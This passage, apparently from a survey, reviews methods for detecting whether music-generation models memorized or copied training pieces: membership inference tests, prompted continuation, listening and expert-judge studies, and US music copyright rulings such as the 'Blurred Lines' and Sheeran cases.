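loss(x) = −(1/T) · Σ log₂ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Training lowers a model's loss on the training pieces, so the test flags a piece as part of the training corpus if its loss is below a threshold. To set the threshold, the auditor needs pieces that were definitely not in the corpus. With 1,000 such pieces, a threshold just above the tenth-lowest loss flags ten of them, a false-positive rate of 1%.

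Researchers usually report two figures. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate is the share of training pieces that the test flags when its threshold is set to wrongly flag 1% of outside pieces. Random guessing scores 1%. The AUC, or area under the curve, summarizes performance across all thresholds. It is the probability that the test rates a randomly chosen training piece as more likely to be in the training data than a randomly chosen outside piece, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. The first figure matters more for accusing someone of training on a piece, because a test can have a respectable AUC and still detect almost no training pieces at a threshold that keeps false positives rare.

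The main difficulty is that some music is easy to predict whether or not the model has seen it. Fathi's folk-tune model needed 0.19 bits per token where the preceding bar had already occurred in the tune, and 0.93 bits where it hadn't. An unseen tune with 71% of its tokens after a repeated bar would average about 0.40 bits per token, and one with 20% would average about 0.78.

That difference is larger than the advantage a model gets from training on another version of the same piece. *Beyond File-Level Splits* tested 100 pairs of versions and found that this exposure cut the loss by 20% to 27% for three Transformers and by 30% for MIDI-GPT, compared with training on unrelated music. The reduction was less than 5% for two older kinds of network. MIDI-GPT's reduction grew with training, from 4% after 5,000 steps to 30% after 20,000.

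None of these models had trained on the test file, yet a membership test could easily flag it as training data. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) found more generally that these tests often misclassify close neighbours of training examples as members. This matters a great deal to an arranger or pianist who claims that the developer used one particular file, but it may not matter much to a songwriter, since a cover version in the corpus still contains the song.

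### TS-RaMIA

*TS-RaMIA* (Liu, Sang and colleagues, 2026) presents a three-step membership test for symbolic music that is meant to remove these confounding factors.

The test first matches training and outside pieces by length and calibrates the scores. A longer piece gives the model more history to predict from, so if the training pieces are longer on average, a test could separate the two groups without detecting any memorization. The number of notes per bar has a similar effect.

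Next, the test selects the structural tokens (those marking bar lines, positions within the bar and tempo) that are hardest for the model to predict. It uses 64 of them, according to the project's web page (Liu, 2025). Averaging over the whole piece would dilute the signal. For example, if training raises the probability of 64 tokens from 0.02 to 0.2, each gains 3.3 bits, but the average gain over a piece of 4,000 tokens is only 0.05 bits per token, far less than the normal difference between two pieces.

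Finally, a small classifier combines several such scores, including scores at four sampling temperatures from 0.8 to 1.5. Liu, Sang and colleagues checked it by cross-validation, training it on some of the pieces and testing it on the rest. They balanced the composers across the groups so an uneven mix of styles wouldn't produce a false signal.

| Model | Test | AUC | Training pieces detected at 1% false positives |
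|---|---|---|---|
| 67-million-parameter Transformer trained on MAESTRO | TS-RaMIA | 0.826 | 14.6% |
| The same Transformer | Baseline after removing the confounding factors | 0.563 | Not given |
| NotaGen | TS-RaMIA | 0.73 | 8.9% |

The baseline's AUC of 0.563 suggests that an ordinary prediction score contains little information about membership once length and density are controlled for. TS-RaMIA does much better, but it still misses about 85% of the training pieces at the strict threshold.

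The result on MAESTRO may partly reflect the performances rather than the compositions. Fathi notes that every MAESTRO file has the same nominal tempo of 120 beats per minute, regardless of the tempo the pianist played. Unless the researchers added the real beats, the position tokens record where each note fell on an arbitrary grid. These positions would differ in another performance of the same sonata, so a model that predicts them well may have memorized one pianist's timing. The test detected fewer of NotaGen's training pieces, which are scores and have no such timing.

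The method is also hard for a composer to use on a commercial model. The classifier learns from pieces known to be in the corpus, and a developer who keeps the corpus secret won't supply them. The composer would have to train the classifier on a different model and hope that it transfers to the commercial one.

### What a detection means for one composer

At the strict threshold, the test flags 14.6% of the MAESTRO model's training pieces and 1% of outside pieces. A flag is therefore 14.6 times as likely for a training piece, and it multiplies the odds of membership by that number:

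odds after the test = odds before the test × 14.6

For NotaGen the factor is 8.9. If the test doesn't flag the piece, the odds for the MAESTRO model fall only slightly, to about 0.86 (0.854/0.99) times their previous value.

| Probability of membership before the test | After a flag, MAESTRO model | After a flag, NotaGen | After no flag, MAESTRO model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 8% | 0.9% |
| 10% | 62% | 50% | 9% |
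| 50% | 94% | 90% | 46% |
| 90% | 99% | 99% | 89% |

The first row might describe a composer whose scores circulate only among friends, and the last a composer whose work is on a website that the developer admits downloading. The same flag leaves the first composer's claim improbable and adds little to the second's, which was already strong, so it is most useful for cases between these two.

As an example of the first row, 1,000 composers might each submit one piece, with ten of those pieces in the corpus. The test would flag one or two of those ten and about ten of the other 990, so most of the composers with a positive result would be wrong to accuse the developer of training on their piece.

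These figures assume that the false-positive rate is 1%. MAESTRO has only 314 held-out performances, so if the researchers used them all, the threshold depends on about three of them. The true rate could then be anywhere from 0.2% to 2.8%. At 2.8%, a flag would multiply the odds that a piece was in the training data by only about five.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that an owner who claims a model was trained on their piece must show that the test would be unlikely to flag the piece if it hadn't been. Measuring that probability directly would mean retraining the model without the piece, which outsiders can't do, and a false positive rate measured on other pieces may not apply to this one. For example, a very conventional hymn might have a low loss on every model trained on hymns.

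They suggest three sounder kinds of proof: canaries, watermarked data and extraction of the data from the model. A canary is an item made for the test and placed where a developer may collect it as training data. For example, a composer could write 1,000 versions of an ornament that all sound equally natural, choose one at random and publish it. If the model was not trained on the published version, the chance that it gives that version a higher probability than all the other 999 is one in 1,000. This false-positive rate is known because the choice was random, whereas the rate for ordinary membership inference is unknown. But the method can't protect music that was already published without a canary.

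### Results close to chance

Chow, Samiullah and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of Membership Inference on Generative Music*, tested MuseGAN, an older model that generates piano rolls for five instruments. MuseGAN trains two networks against each other: a generator that produces music and a discriminator that scores how much a piece resembles real training data. If the discriminator has memorized its training pieces, it should give them higher scores.

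The researchers trained one model on half of a collection of 21,425 pieces. They then ranked excerpts from both halves by the discriminator's score and labelled the top half of the ranking as training data. On average, 50.4% of the training excerpts received that label, about what guessing would achieve.

Chow and colleagues then trained a second model for ten times as many rounds on a tenth of the collection, to make it overfit. The success rate fell to 11%, which they describe as even worse performance. But this was slightly better than chance, because training data now made up only 2,639 of the 26,154 excerpts and guessing would have had a success rate of 10.1%. The accuracy was about 82%, the same as random labels would have achieved.

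Their other test needs only the model's output. It generates many samples g₁, …, gₙ and calculates the share that fall within a distance ε of a piece x:

f(x) = (1/n) · (number of samples with d(gᵢ, x) ≤ ε)

A high share should indicate a training piece, but accuracy stayed between 48% and 51%. A version of the test that compared all the training pieces with all the outside pieces was right every time. Chow and colleagues give this perfect score little weight, because each result is a single comparison that can only be right or wrong. If the training pieces had fewer notes, that alone could make them closer to the generated samples at every checkpoint.

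Chow and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results. MuseGAN may not have overfitted much, because of its design or their limited computing power. Alternatively, symbolic music may be so repetitive and limited in range that training pieces are hard to tell from others. They also acknowledge that their distance measure, which compares piano rolls cell by cell, may not reflect musical similarity.

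TS-RaMIA's results count against the second explanation as a general rule, since MAESTRO and NotaGen are symbolic too. The first explanation fits other evidence better. In *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models*, Proboszcz, Korszun and colleagues (2025) ran six membership tests on FIGARO, a symbolic model with 88 million parameters trained on about 176,000 Lakh MIDI files. The AUCs ranged from 0.49 to 0.52, and the tests detected 1.0% to 1.2% of training files at a 1% false-positive rate. FIGARO has about 500 parameters per training file. The MAESTRO model has about 70,000 per performance if it used the standard training set, so it could memorize each performance in far more detail.

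Duplicates in the Lakh dataset probably made it look harder to detect whether a piece was in FIGARO's training data than it is, but only slightly. If 30% of the files outside the training set had a copy in it and were indistinguishable from its members, removing them would raise the best AUC from 0.517 to about 0.52.

### Testing a whole catalogue

A weak signal can become clear when an auditor combines many pieces, a method Proboszcz and colleagues call dataset inference. They score a set of suspected training pieces and an equal number of outside pieces, then run a statistical test of whether the suspected set has a higher average score. At a significance level of 0.01, they needed about 300 samples for FIGARO, which is more than most composers have but which a publisher might have. For TANGO, an audio model with a much smaller training set, they needed only 20.

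The two sets must come from the same distribution. If a publisher compares its released songs with unreleased demos, a model may predict the released songs better even if it never trained on them, because professional editing has usually made those files tidier. With 300 pieces, even a small difference of this kind would be statistically significant. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a controlled study of the language model OLMo 2, warns that differences between domains can look like evidence of membership. It also found that error rates for long documents were too high to support an individual accusation.

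### Tests that see only the output

Most commercial systems don't reveal their probabilities, so an outsider has to work from the music they return. In *Auditing Training Data in Generative Music Models via Black-Box Membership Inference*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) propose a test for audio models that take text prompts. A program writes a caption for the track in question, gives it to the model and compares the result with the track. They hypothesize that the two will be more alike if the model was trained on the track. They train a classifier to recognize this likeness using other models whose training data is public, then apply it to the model under test.

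The classifier's best accuracy was 98.6%, with a false-positive rate of 1.9%. That would be far better than any result for symbolic music, but the test was seriously flawed because the training tracks were existing recordings, while another AI system had generated all the outside tracks. The classifier could have scored well by distinguishing recordings from AI-generated tracks, without detecting whether a track was in the training data.

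Several details support this explanation. The most successful version analysed low-level acoustic patterns, which can reveal that a track is synthetic. For one model, the classifier reached 96.6% accuracy after only ten training examples. A language model that can process audio rated training tracks as only slightly more similar to the generated result than the outside tracks, with averages of 7.44 and 6.94 out of 10. Liu, Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier may partly depend on how they made the outside tracks. Testing it on human recordings that the generative model never trained on would show whether it does, and how often it would wrongly flag a musician's work, which is still unknown.

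Someone with access to a diffusion model's internal states can test it in more detail. *Membership Inference Attack Against Music Diffusion Models via Generative Manifold Perturbation* (2026) disturbs those states during generation and measures how stable the result is. It reports a clear signal on audio from MAESTRO and another collection, but only the developer, or an auditor working with the developer, could run this test on a closed system.

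### Prompted continuation

An auditor can also give a model the opening of a piece and check whether the model continues with the original notes. This test needs only the model's output, and a long match shows which passage the model reproduced. The auditor can compare the continuation with the original using any of the similarity scores for altered copies.

*ChatMusician* (2024) tried a version of this on a language model that writes ABC notation, using instructions for 500 training pieces. It reports that 0.02% of the outputs matched the original exactly and 0.24% shared at least 80% of its tokens. A single match among 500 pieces would be 0.2%, so either the researchers generated many outputs per piece, or the paper printed fractions as percentages and the true rates are 2% and 24%.

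A match isn't always evidence of memorization. The second phrase of the "Ode to Joy" begins with the same twelve notes as the first, so a model that receives the first phrase can write most of the second by copying the prompt. The remaining three notes (D–C–C) are a very common ending. In Fathi's Nottingham test set, 71% of the tokens he scored followed a bar's worth of music that had already occurred in the same tune, and they nearly always matched the token that came after it the first time. In MAESTRO this was true of less than 1% of tokens, so a long match there is harder to explain by repetition. *MusicLM* (2023) reports a similar problem with audio, where approximate matches became more common with longer prompts and the closest ones were unusually monotonous passages.

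An auditor testing whether a piece was in the training data needs to know how often a model would continue it correctly without having trained on it. *Beyond File-Level Splits* measured this. The researchers trained MIDI-GPT and another Transformer on collections with and without other versions of the test pieces. They then gave the models openings of 128 tokens and had them write 512 more. A continuation counted as a match if it shared at least 16 notes over four beats with the original, allowing at most two wrong pitches and two timing differences.

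| Training collection | Matches when other versions were in the corpus | Matches after removing all known versions |
|---|---|---|
| ATEPP, piano performances | 22.4% and 23.9% | 3.3% and 3.9% |
| A cleaned part of the Lakh dataset | 21.9% and 22.3% | 2.4% and 3.2% |

Each cell lists the result for MIDI-GPT first. The models matched the originals about six to nine times as often when the corpus contained another version of the piece, which is strong evidence that they had memorized some of the music. But they also matched about 3% of the time when it didn't. At that rate, an auditor who generated ten independent continuations of an average piece would get at least one match about 26% of the time, and more often if the piece were repetitive.

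Outsiders can't retrain a commercial model, but they can prompt it with control pieces written after its training ended. These should be similar to the pieces being tested in style and amount of repetition. *YuE* included a comparison with cover songs after prompting the model with the lyrics and 30 seconds of each training song, but it had no such control. Running the same test with unseen songs and their lyrics would have shown how much of the similarity came from the prompt.

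If the model's note probabilities are available, the auditor can compare them with those of a second model that never trained on the piece. Suppose the first model gives each of the next forty notes a probability of 0.9 and the second gives each 0.5. The first is then about 16 billion times as likely to generate the whole passage. For a predictable tune, the probabilities might be 0.95 and 0.93. The first model would then generate all forty notes 13% of the time, but it would be only 2.3 times as likely to do so as the second. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* warns that without a valid test, researchers could mistake this kind of chance generation for memorization.

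The second model has to approximate what the first would have been without the piece in its training data. If the second model was trained on pop songs and the piece is an Irish reel, it will predict the reel badly, and the ratio will be large whether or not the first model was trained on the reel. The best second model has the same design as the first and is trained on the same corpus with every version of the piece removed, so the developer is in a much better position to run this test than the composer.

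## What listeners and expert judges can detect

Developers usually have people listen to a model's music as well as measuring it with software. In most listening tests, people say which of two excerpts they prefer or which one a human wrote. Neither question can reveal copying, and a model that copies good composers will do better on both because the copied passages sound like those composers' work.

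### Preference and discrimination tests

*BachProp* (2018), an early paper on the score-writing network discussed earlier, reports a public contest in which people heard two 30-second extracts, each from an hour of MIDI music, and chose the one they preferred. The contest included the output of several models and, as a control, random selections of real pieces from three of the collections. A rating system turned the choices into scores, and the real pieces scored about the same as the music BachProp generated after training on them.

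Those real pieces are what a model would output if it only copied its training files. They scored as well as BachProp, so this kind of contest can't distinguish such a model from one that writes new music.

Discrimination tests have the same problem. In *Bach or Mock?*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained a Transformer on 351 Bach chorales. They then played 36 participants three pairs each, with one chorale by Bach and one by the model in every pair, and asked which was Bach's. The five experts were right for 13 of their 15 pairs (86.7%). With so few pairs, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

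Suppose the model had copied half of its chorales from Bach. The experts would have to guess whenever both chorales were really his, so their accuracy would fall:

0.5 × 0.867 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.68

The developers would probably report this as a great improvement in the model. An expert who recognized both chorales could not say so, because the only question on the test was which one was by Bach.

Fang and colleagues also wrote a grading function, a program that compares a chorale's pitches, rhythms, intervals, harmonies, repetitions and part-writing errors with those typical of Bach. The median grade, where lower is better, was 4.91 for Bach's chorales and 8.94 for the model's, and choosing the chorale with the better grade correctly identified Bach's 92.6% of the time. But an exact copy of a Bach chorale gets the same grade as the original. One of the model's main weaknesses was parallel fifths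 and octaves, which Bach mostly avoided, so copying longer passages from him would have improved its grades.

### A rating study that removed copies first

Yin and colleagues complain that researchers working on deep learning for music often use listeners with too little expertise and don't check whether the output plagiarizes the training data. *New evaluation methods for automatic music generation* (Yin, 2022) describes a listening study that tried to avoid both problems.

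Yin recruited 50 people with considerable musical knowledge, including music students and members of a society for music theory. Nine went through the study too quickly to have heard all the music, which left 41 with a median of 13 years of musical training. Each participant heard 40 excerpts of 20 to 30 seconds, some in the style of Classical string quartets and others of classical piano improvisations, and rated each from 1 to 7 for style, aesthetic pleasure, repetition, melody, harmony and rhythm. Participants knew that the excerpts included both human and generated music, but not which was which.

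The human music received the highest ratings for all six qualities. Among the models, MAIA Markov did as well as Music Transformer on the style of the string quartets. None of the questions was about copying.

Before the study, Yin calculated the originality of the generated string quartet excerpts and replaced any that scored below the confidence interval for human music. Yin replaced 56% of the excerpts by Music Transformer and 44% of those by MusicVAE, a network that compresses music into a short code and reconstructs it. No excerpts by MAIA Markov or a fourth model needed replacing.

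Without this filter, participants would have rated many passages partly written by Haydn, Mozart or Beethoven as if they were the models' own work. The percentages probably overstate plagiarism, though, because the interval describes the mean score of the human excerpts, not individual excerpts. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 39% of the human excerpts behind the baseline would have failed the filter. Even so, the cut-off alone cannot explain the difference between losing more than half of the excerpts and losing none.

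The filter couldn't handle the uneven timing of piano performances, so Yin didn't apply it to the piano excerpts. Twenty-five of these came from Listen to Transformer, a web radio station that plays the output of a Music Transformer trained on more than 10,000 hours of piano recordings. In one of these excerpts, some participants recognized the main motif of "Carol of the Bells," which Mykola Leontovych composed in 1914.

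The radio station's excerpts also received higher ratings for all six qualities than the piano music from Yin's own version of Music Transformer. Yin thinks the difference in training data is the most likely reason, and one copied motif couldn't explain such a large gap. But the other 24 excerpts may have contained passages copied from less famous pieces, and the ratings wouldn't have shown the copying.

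Recognition is unreliable even when listeners know a lot of music. Each excerpt in the study had six or seven listeners on average. If one listener in twenty knows the source of a copied passage, there is about a 71% chance that nobody who hears the excerpt will recognize it. A listener who recognizes it also has to say so in an optional comment box, and only 305 of the 1,640 responses included a comment.

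In announcing the results, the University of York (2023) said that AI-generated music was inferior to human music and that faults in the algorithms could lead to copyright infringement. The first finding came from the listeners' ratings, but almost all the evidence for the second came from software.

### Asking about plagiarism directly

A more direct test is to play listeners two pieces and ask whether one copies the other. *Understanding Human Perception of Music Plagiarism Through a Computational Approach* (Hwang and Hwang, 2024) proposes a study of how much melody, rhythm and chords each contribute to that judgment. The paper reports no participants or results, so it is not yet evidence about how people weigh the three features.

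The plan starts with five new piano tracks of about 30 seconds. A program would change the melody, rhythm and chords independently, each by roughly 0%, 30%, 50% or 100%. This gives 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 combinations, or 62 without the unchanged and completely changed versions. Each participant would hear 15 random pairs and, for each pair, say whether it seemed plagiarized, rate the similarity as a percentage and briefly explain the answer.

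This design could help auditors choose a similarity threshold for software. Changing 30% of a melody's notes gives it an edit similarity of about 0.7 to the original. If most listeners still called the result plagiarized, a threshold of 0.8 would be too high. Using new tracks also prevents listeners from relying on their memory of a famous song.

However, the plan compares every altered track with the original it came from and includes no pairs of independently written tracks, so the study couldn't show how often people hear plagiarism in music that is similar by coincidence. It would also need many participants. If Hwang and Hwang made all 62 versions of each track, there would be 310 pairs, and 100 participants would give only about five judgments per pair in total.

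### Listening to the closest matches

*Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, the audit of an audio model discussed earlier, combined software with listening. The model generates stems, recordings of single instrumental parts, from a short recorded prompt and sometimes an accompaniment. Four programs searched the training data for the stems closest to 994 generated ones and flagged 171 of the generated stems for people to check. Different programs sometimes matched the same generated stem to different training stems, so people had 213 matches to judge. The study concerns audio, but most of its questions would also work for symbolic music.

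The three listeners were all authors of the paper. They heard the generated stem, the matching training stem and the full recording from which the prompt came, each on its own and with its accompaniment. They didn't know which program had found the match, and each of them heard the matches in a different random order. *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs* sets out the questions they had to answer:

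- Is the training stem a second copy of the recording used as the prompt?
- Do the generated stem and the training stem contain the same composition? For this question, the listeners ignored the sound of the instruments and compared the notes.
- Is the shared material commonplace? The listeners asked themselves whether using it in their own music would raise a concern about plagiarism.
- If it isn't commonplace, do the two stems also sound like the same recording? If they don't, is the copied part central to the piece or incidental?

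The hardest cases included melodies that differed by one syncopated note, chords with their notes arranged differently, and synthesizer effects that could be mistaken for notes.

All three listeners chose the same category for 178 matches (84%). They agreed on whether there was any memorization for 191 matches (90%). The researchers also report Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

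κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here P is how often two listeners agree on average, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.75 for the categories and 0.82 for memorization. Correcting for chance matters because most of the matches weren't memorization, so two listeners who usually answered "no" would often agree without listening. For the memorization question, two listeners agreed 93% of the time on average, and a kappa of 0.82 implies that chance agreement was about 62%.

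The majority vote decided each category, and the listeners settled the five matches on which all three disagreed by listening together. These are the results:

| Judgment | Generated stems |
|---|---|
| Same composition and same sound as a training stem | 1 |
| Same composition with a different sound | 0 |
| Match with a second copy of the prompt's recording | 31 |
| Unrelated, or only commonplace material in common | 139 |

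In the 31 duplicate cases, the generated stem resembled both the prompt and its duplicate, because the training data contained some recordings twice. Listeners can't tell whether the model copied the prompt or reproduced the recording from memory. The researchers count these cases as memorization, but only one of the 994 generated stems clearly reproduced a recording that the model hadn't received as a prompt, and all three listeners agreed on that case.

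Listening also showed that the software was unreliable on its own. The best program found 29 of the 32 confirmed cases, but 30 of the 59 stems it flagged were false alarms. Another program flagged 60 stems, ten of which shared only commonplace material with the training data. CLAP, which compares the general sound of recordings, found only one confirmed case.

The main weakness is that nobody listened to the 823 stems that the programs didn't flag, so the number of copies found is a minimum. If the listeners had checked a random sample of 100 of these and found no copies, they could have been 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the unflagged stems were copies, though that would still allow for around 25 missed copies. Independent listeners would have been better, since the researchers were judging their own model.

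### Expert judges of folk tunes

The AI Music Generation Challenge, which Bob Sturm organized, asked experts in traditional music to check generated tunes for plagiarism from memory. The first challenge was for Irish double jigs in the style of Francis O'Neill's 1907 collection. Each participant submitted 10,000 tunes, and the organizers chose five of these at random for the judges. According to the rules in the Joint Conference on AI Music Creativity's *AI Music Generation Challenge 2020* (2020), two judges assessed each tune without knowing which system wrote it. They had to check for plagiarism first and, if they found any, name the original tune and reject the generated one before considering its quality.

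If judges must name the original when they say a tune is copied, anyone can look up the original and compare the two. This also prevents judges from rejecting a tune just because it sounds familiar.

The second challenge was for slängpolska tunes, a kind of Swedish dance music. Sturm (2022) reports in *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2021* that the five judges, all professional musicians and experts in the style, also began by rejecting plagiarized tunes.

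The most detailed evidence comes from the 2022 challenge on Irish reels, described in *The Ai Music Generation Challenge 2022* (Sturm, 2023). Four experts judged 50 tunes from five systems. For each system, the participant chose one tune and the organizers picked nine at random. The judges rejected two tunes as plagiarized and named the originals, "The Dairy Maid" and "Green Garters." That is 4% of the tunes, but with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%.

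Three programs checked the same tunes. Two compared the tunes' intervals with those of the 350 reels in O'Neill's collection, and the third looked for shared patterns of six symbols. Each program found only one of the two plagiarized tunes. Both interval programs also flagged a tune that the human judges had accepted.

The judges may have done better because they know many versions of a tune and aren't limited to one collection, while an interval search depends on the printed version on file. But the comparison partly favours the judges, because their decisions defined the right answers. If both the judges and the programs missed a copy, the results wouldn't show it.

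The discussions show that experts can hear the same similarity and disagree about whether it is plagiarism. Two judges thought the first part of one tune was "90% 'The Abbey' reel," and one of them added that the second part could serve as a third part for "The Abbey." Another judge pointed out that many traditional tunes are quite similar and said it would be harsh to call this one completely plagiarized. The tune stayed in the competition. A similarity score for the whole tune would have understated the first part's resemblance to "The Abbey."

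Even expert judges can admire a copied tune. Sturm lists one judge's five favourites "that were not plagiarised," which suggests that this judge had also chosen at least one copied tune. Another judge suspected that the eventual winner was plagiarized "since it was so good," but couldn't identify a source. A third loved one of the runners-up and hoped it was new, but acknowledged that it might be an existing tune they didn't know.

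A tune's quality is a poor guide to whether a person or a model wrote it. *Statistical evaluation of abc-formatted music at the levels of items and corpora* (2023) reports that a tune generated by folk-rnn won first place in the 2020 challenge, while the experts considered "The Jolly Joker," a real tune from O'Neill's collection, very poor.

A judge's failure to recognize a tune is weak evidence that it is original, because no musician is likely to remember every tune in a corpus as large as folk-rnn's. Expert judging is also slow. In 2022, the four judges spent a total of 23 hours scoring some of the submitted tunes. At that rate, judging all 5,000 would have taken about 2,300 hours.

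### Designing a listening test for copying

A better test would have a program find the training passage most similar to each generated excerpt, and then have listeners compare the two side by side. Listeners wouldn't need to know the original already, a requirement that was the main limitation of Yin's study and Sturm's challenges.

Listeners who expect to hear copies may find them everywhere, so the test also needs pairs from human music. The auditor can take held-out pieces that have no other versions in the corpus, find their closest matches there and mix these pairs with the others. A full test would include four kinds of pair, without telling the listeners which is which:

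| Pair | What it measures |
|---|---|
| A generated excerpt and its closest training passage | How often listeners hear copying in the model's output |
| A held-out human excerpt and its closest training passage | How often they hear copying in human music |
| A training passage and a deliberately altered copy | Which changes prevent listeners from noticing a copy |
| A generated excerpt with a low similarity score and its closest training passage | Whether the software's scores miss audible copies |

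The important result is the difference between the first two rows, and smaller differences take more pairs to detect. An auditor needs about 75 pairs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 20% and 5% at the usual significance level, and about 430 of each kind for a difference between 10% and 5%.

The dispute over "The Abbey" shows why the test should have separate questions about similarity and plagiarism. Listeners can first say whether they hear the same tune and mark where it begins. Those who hear it can then say whether the shared material is commonplace, and whether a musician who used it should credit the original. An auditor who asked only about plagiarism couldn't tell whether two listeners disagreed because they heard the music differently or because they had different standards for plagiarism.

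Experts in the style can best judge whether a phrase is commonplace, because a beginner may think an ordinary cadence is distinctive. Ordinary listeners can show whether an audience would notice a resemblance, which also matters to some courts. The auditor should report the two groups' results separately, since an average could hide a copy that most experts recognize but most other listeners don't.

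Playback matters more for symbolic music than for audio, because the auditor has to choose the sound. The two excerpts being compared should have the same instrument, tempo and key, so that listeners compare the notes. Small playback errors can change a judge's opinion. In Sturm's 2022 challenge, one judge called a tune undanceable because the audio file rendered its opening notes badly, but liked it very much after hearing it without them. Giving experts the written scores as well would help.

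The pairs should appear in random order, and some should appear twice to check whether listeners are consistent. This check can exclude many listeners, as it did in the study of pop melodies described earlier.

At least three people who had no part in developing the model should judge each pair. The auditor should report each judge's answers as well as the majority vote, and kappa as well as the percentage of agreement. Reporting kappa is especially important when copies are rare. If two listeners each pick 2% of the pairs at random and call them copies, they will agree on about 96% of all pairs, but kappa will be close to zero.

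## How courts decide that two pieces are too similar

Courts have to give a yes or no answer rather than a similarity score. They also have to establish facts that can't be determined by comparing notes, such as who owns the older song and whether the later composer ever heard it. Most research on music cases uses disputes from the United States.

### The steps of a US claim

Under the Supreme Court's 1991 decision in Feist v. Rural, quoted in Authors Alliance's *On Memorization*, a claimant must prove ownership of a valid copyright and copying of original parts of the work. In music cases, proving copying means showing that the defendant actually copied the song and that the copied material included enough protected expression to make the songs "substantially similar."

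A recorded song usually has two copyrights, one for the composition (the notes and any words) and one for the recording. The cases discussed here concern compositions.

Defendants rarely admit to copying, so claimants usually try to show that the defendant had a reasonable chance to hear the song, known as access, and that the similarities make copying likely. Coincidence is a complete defence. Two people who independently write the same song each get a copyright in it, as Yuan, Cronin and colleagues (2023) explain in *Perceptual and automated estimates of infringement in 40 music copyright cases*.

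Ronald Selle claimed that the Bee Gees' "How Deep Is Your Love" copied his unpublished song "Let It End." A jury agreed, but the trial judge overturned the verdict, and in 1984 an appeal court upheld that decision in Selle v. Gibb because Selle had not proved access. A resemblance so close that coincidence seems impossible, which lawyers call striking similarity, can help to prove access, but the appeal court still required some evidence that the Bee Gees could have heard the song.

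A court can find infringement even when the copying wasn't deliberate. In Bright Tunes v. Harrisongs (1976), the judge compared George Harrison's "My Sweet Lord" with "He's So Fine," a 1963 hit by the Chiffons. He didn't believe Harrison had copied on purpose, but concluded that Harrison had subconsciously remembered the song, and found him liable. The judge said that neither of the two short phrases in the melody was new, but that it was unusual to repeat one four times and then the other four times. A search for short patterns would give little weight to either phrase and could miss that arrangement.

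Under the rule on subconscious copying, a musician who publishes a tune generated by a model can't defend against an infringement claim by showing good faith alone. The claimant would still have to show how the new tune came to copy the older song.

### Experts and ordinary listeners

The claimant next has to prove that the defendant took too much. Since Arnstein v. Porter (1946), US courts have given great weight to the reaction of ordinary listeners. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, uses two tests, and a claimant has to pass both. In the extrinsic test, experts divide the songs into elements such as melody, rhythm and harmony, and the court sets aside any that copyright doesn't protect. In the intrinsic test, the jury judges whether the songs give a similar overall impression.

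Yuan and colleagues reprint a jury instruction that an earlier researcher, Lund, adapted from real ones. It tells jurors to consider the aspects of the claimant's song that aren't common in the genre or in music generally. The copying must be significant in quantity and quality, but a small passage can be enough if it is important.

Lund tested this instruction in 2011 with melodies from two court cases. Changing the tempo, key or instruments changed people's verdicts, even though the melodies stayed the same. A jury's decision could therefore depend on which version it hears.

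In the dispute over "Blurred Lines," by Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams, and Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up," the parties disagreed about whether the jury should hear Gaye's full recording or only a performance of the sheet music filed with the Copyright Office. The jury found infringement, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in 2018, with an award of more than $5 million. One of the three judges dissented, arguing that the Gaye family's expert had assembled short snippets that copyright didn't protect individually.

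Yuan and colleagues compared the "signature phrases" the expert had identified. They found that 45% of the notes were identical, which wasn't significantly more than they would expect from two random melodies on the same scales (p = 0.2).

### Commonplace building blocks

Later decisions have made it harder to win a case over commonplace material. Skidmore v. Led Zeppelin (2020) concerned the opening of "Stairway to Heaven" and "Taurus," an instrumental by the band Spirit. Both contain a line that descends by semitones in a minor key. The jury found that Led Zeppelin had access to "Taurus" but that the two works weren't substantially similar. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict, noting that copyright doesn't protect common elements such as descending chromatic scales.

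The court also abandoned its "inverse ratio rule," under which a claimant with stronger proof of access needed to show less similarity. This change helps AI developers because, if a model's training corpus contains almost every published song, access is easy to prove for any of them, and the old rule would have lowered the similarity required in every case.

Gray v. Hudson (2022) was about a repeating eight-note figure in Katy Perry's "Dark Horse" and an earlier one in "Joyful Noise," by the rapper Flame. A jury awarded $2.8 million, but the trial judge set the verdict aside and the Ninth Circuit agreed. Both figures begin with the scale degrees 3–3–3–3–2–2 in an even rhythm. Four of the five intervals between those notes are zero, so a search for interval patterns would find this sequence in many unrelated pieces. The Ninth Circuit considered the shared material a conventional arrangement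 of musical building blocks, and said that protecting it would come close to giving one songwriter a monopoly over it.

In Structured Asset Sales v. Sheeran (2024), the federal appeals court in New York applied similar reasoning to harmony. Structured Asset Sales owned a share of the rights in "Let's Get It On," another song recorded by Marvin Gaye, and said that Ed Sheeran's "Thinking Out Loud" copied its four-chord progression and the syncopated rhythm of its chord changes. The company argued that the combination was original even if neither element was. The court held that the combination was too commonplace to protect, and in 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

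Copyright can still protect a combination of common elements, as the Harrison case shows. But Yuan and colleagues report that courts appear to be moving towards requiring "virtual identity" between the two versions when the individual elements are unprotected. An auditor who wants to reflect these decisions should therefore measure how rare the whole combination is, as well as how rare each part is.

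For many older US songs, the protected composition is symbolic music. Because the older works in the Led Zeppelin and Sheeran cases fell under a 1909 law, the courts limited the comparison to the sheet music deposited with the Copyright Office, and details that appeared only in the recordings didn't count.

### No number of notes is safe

*Court decisions on music plagiarism and the predictive value of similarity algorithms* (Müllensiefen and Pendzich, 2009) explains that courts consider the musical material in much more detail than a count of notes or bars. It rejects the belief, held by many musicians, that copying is legal below some fixed number of either.

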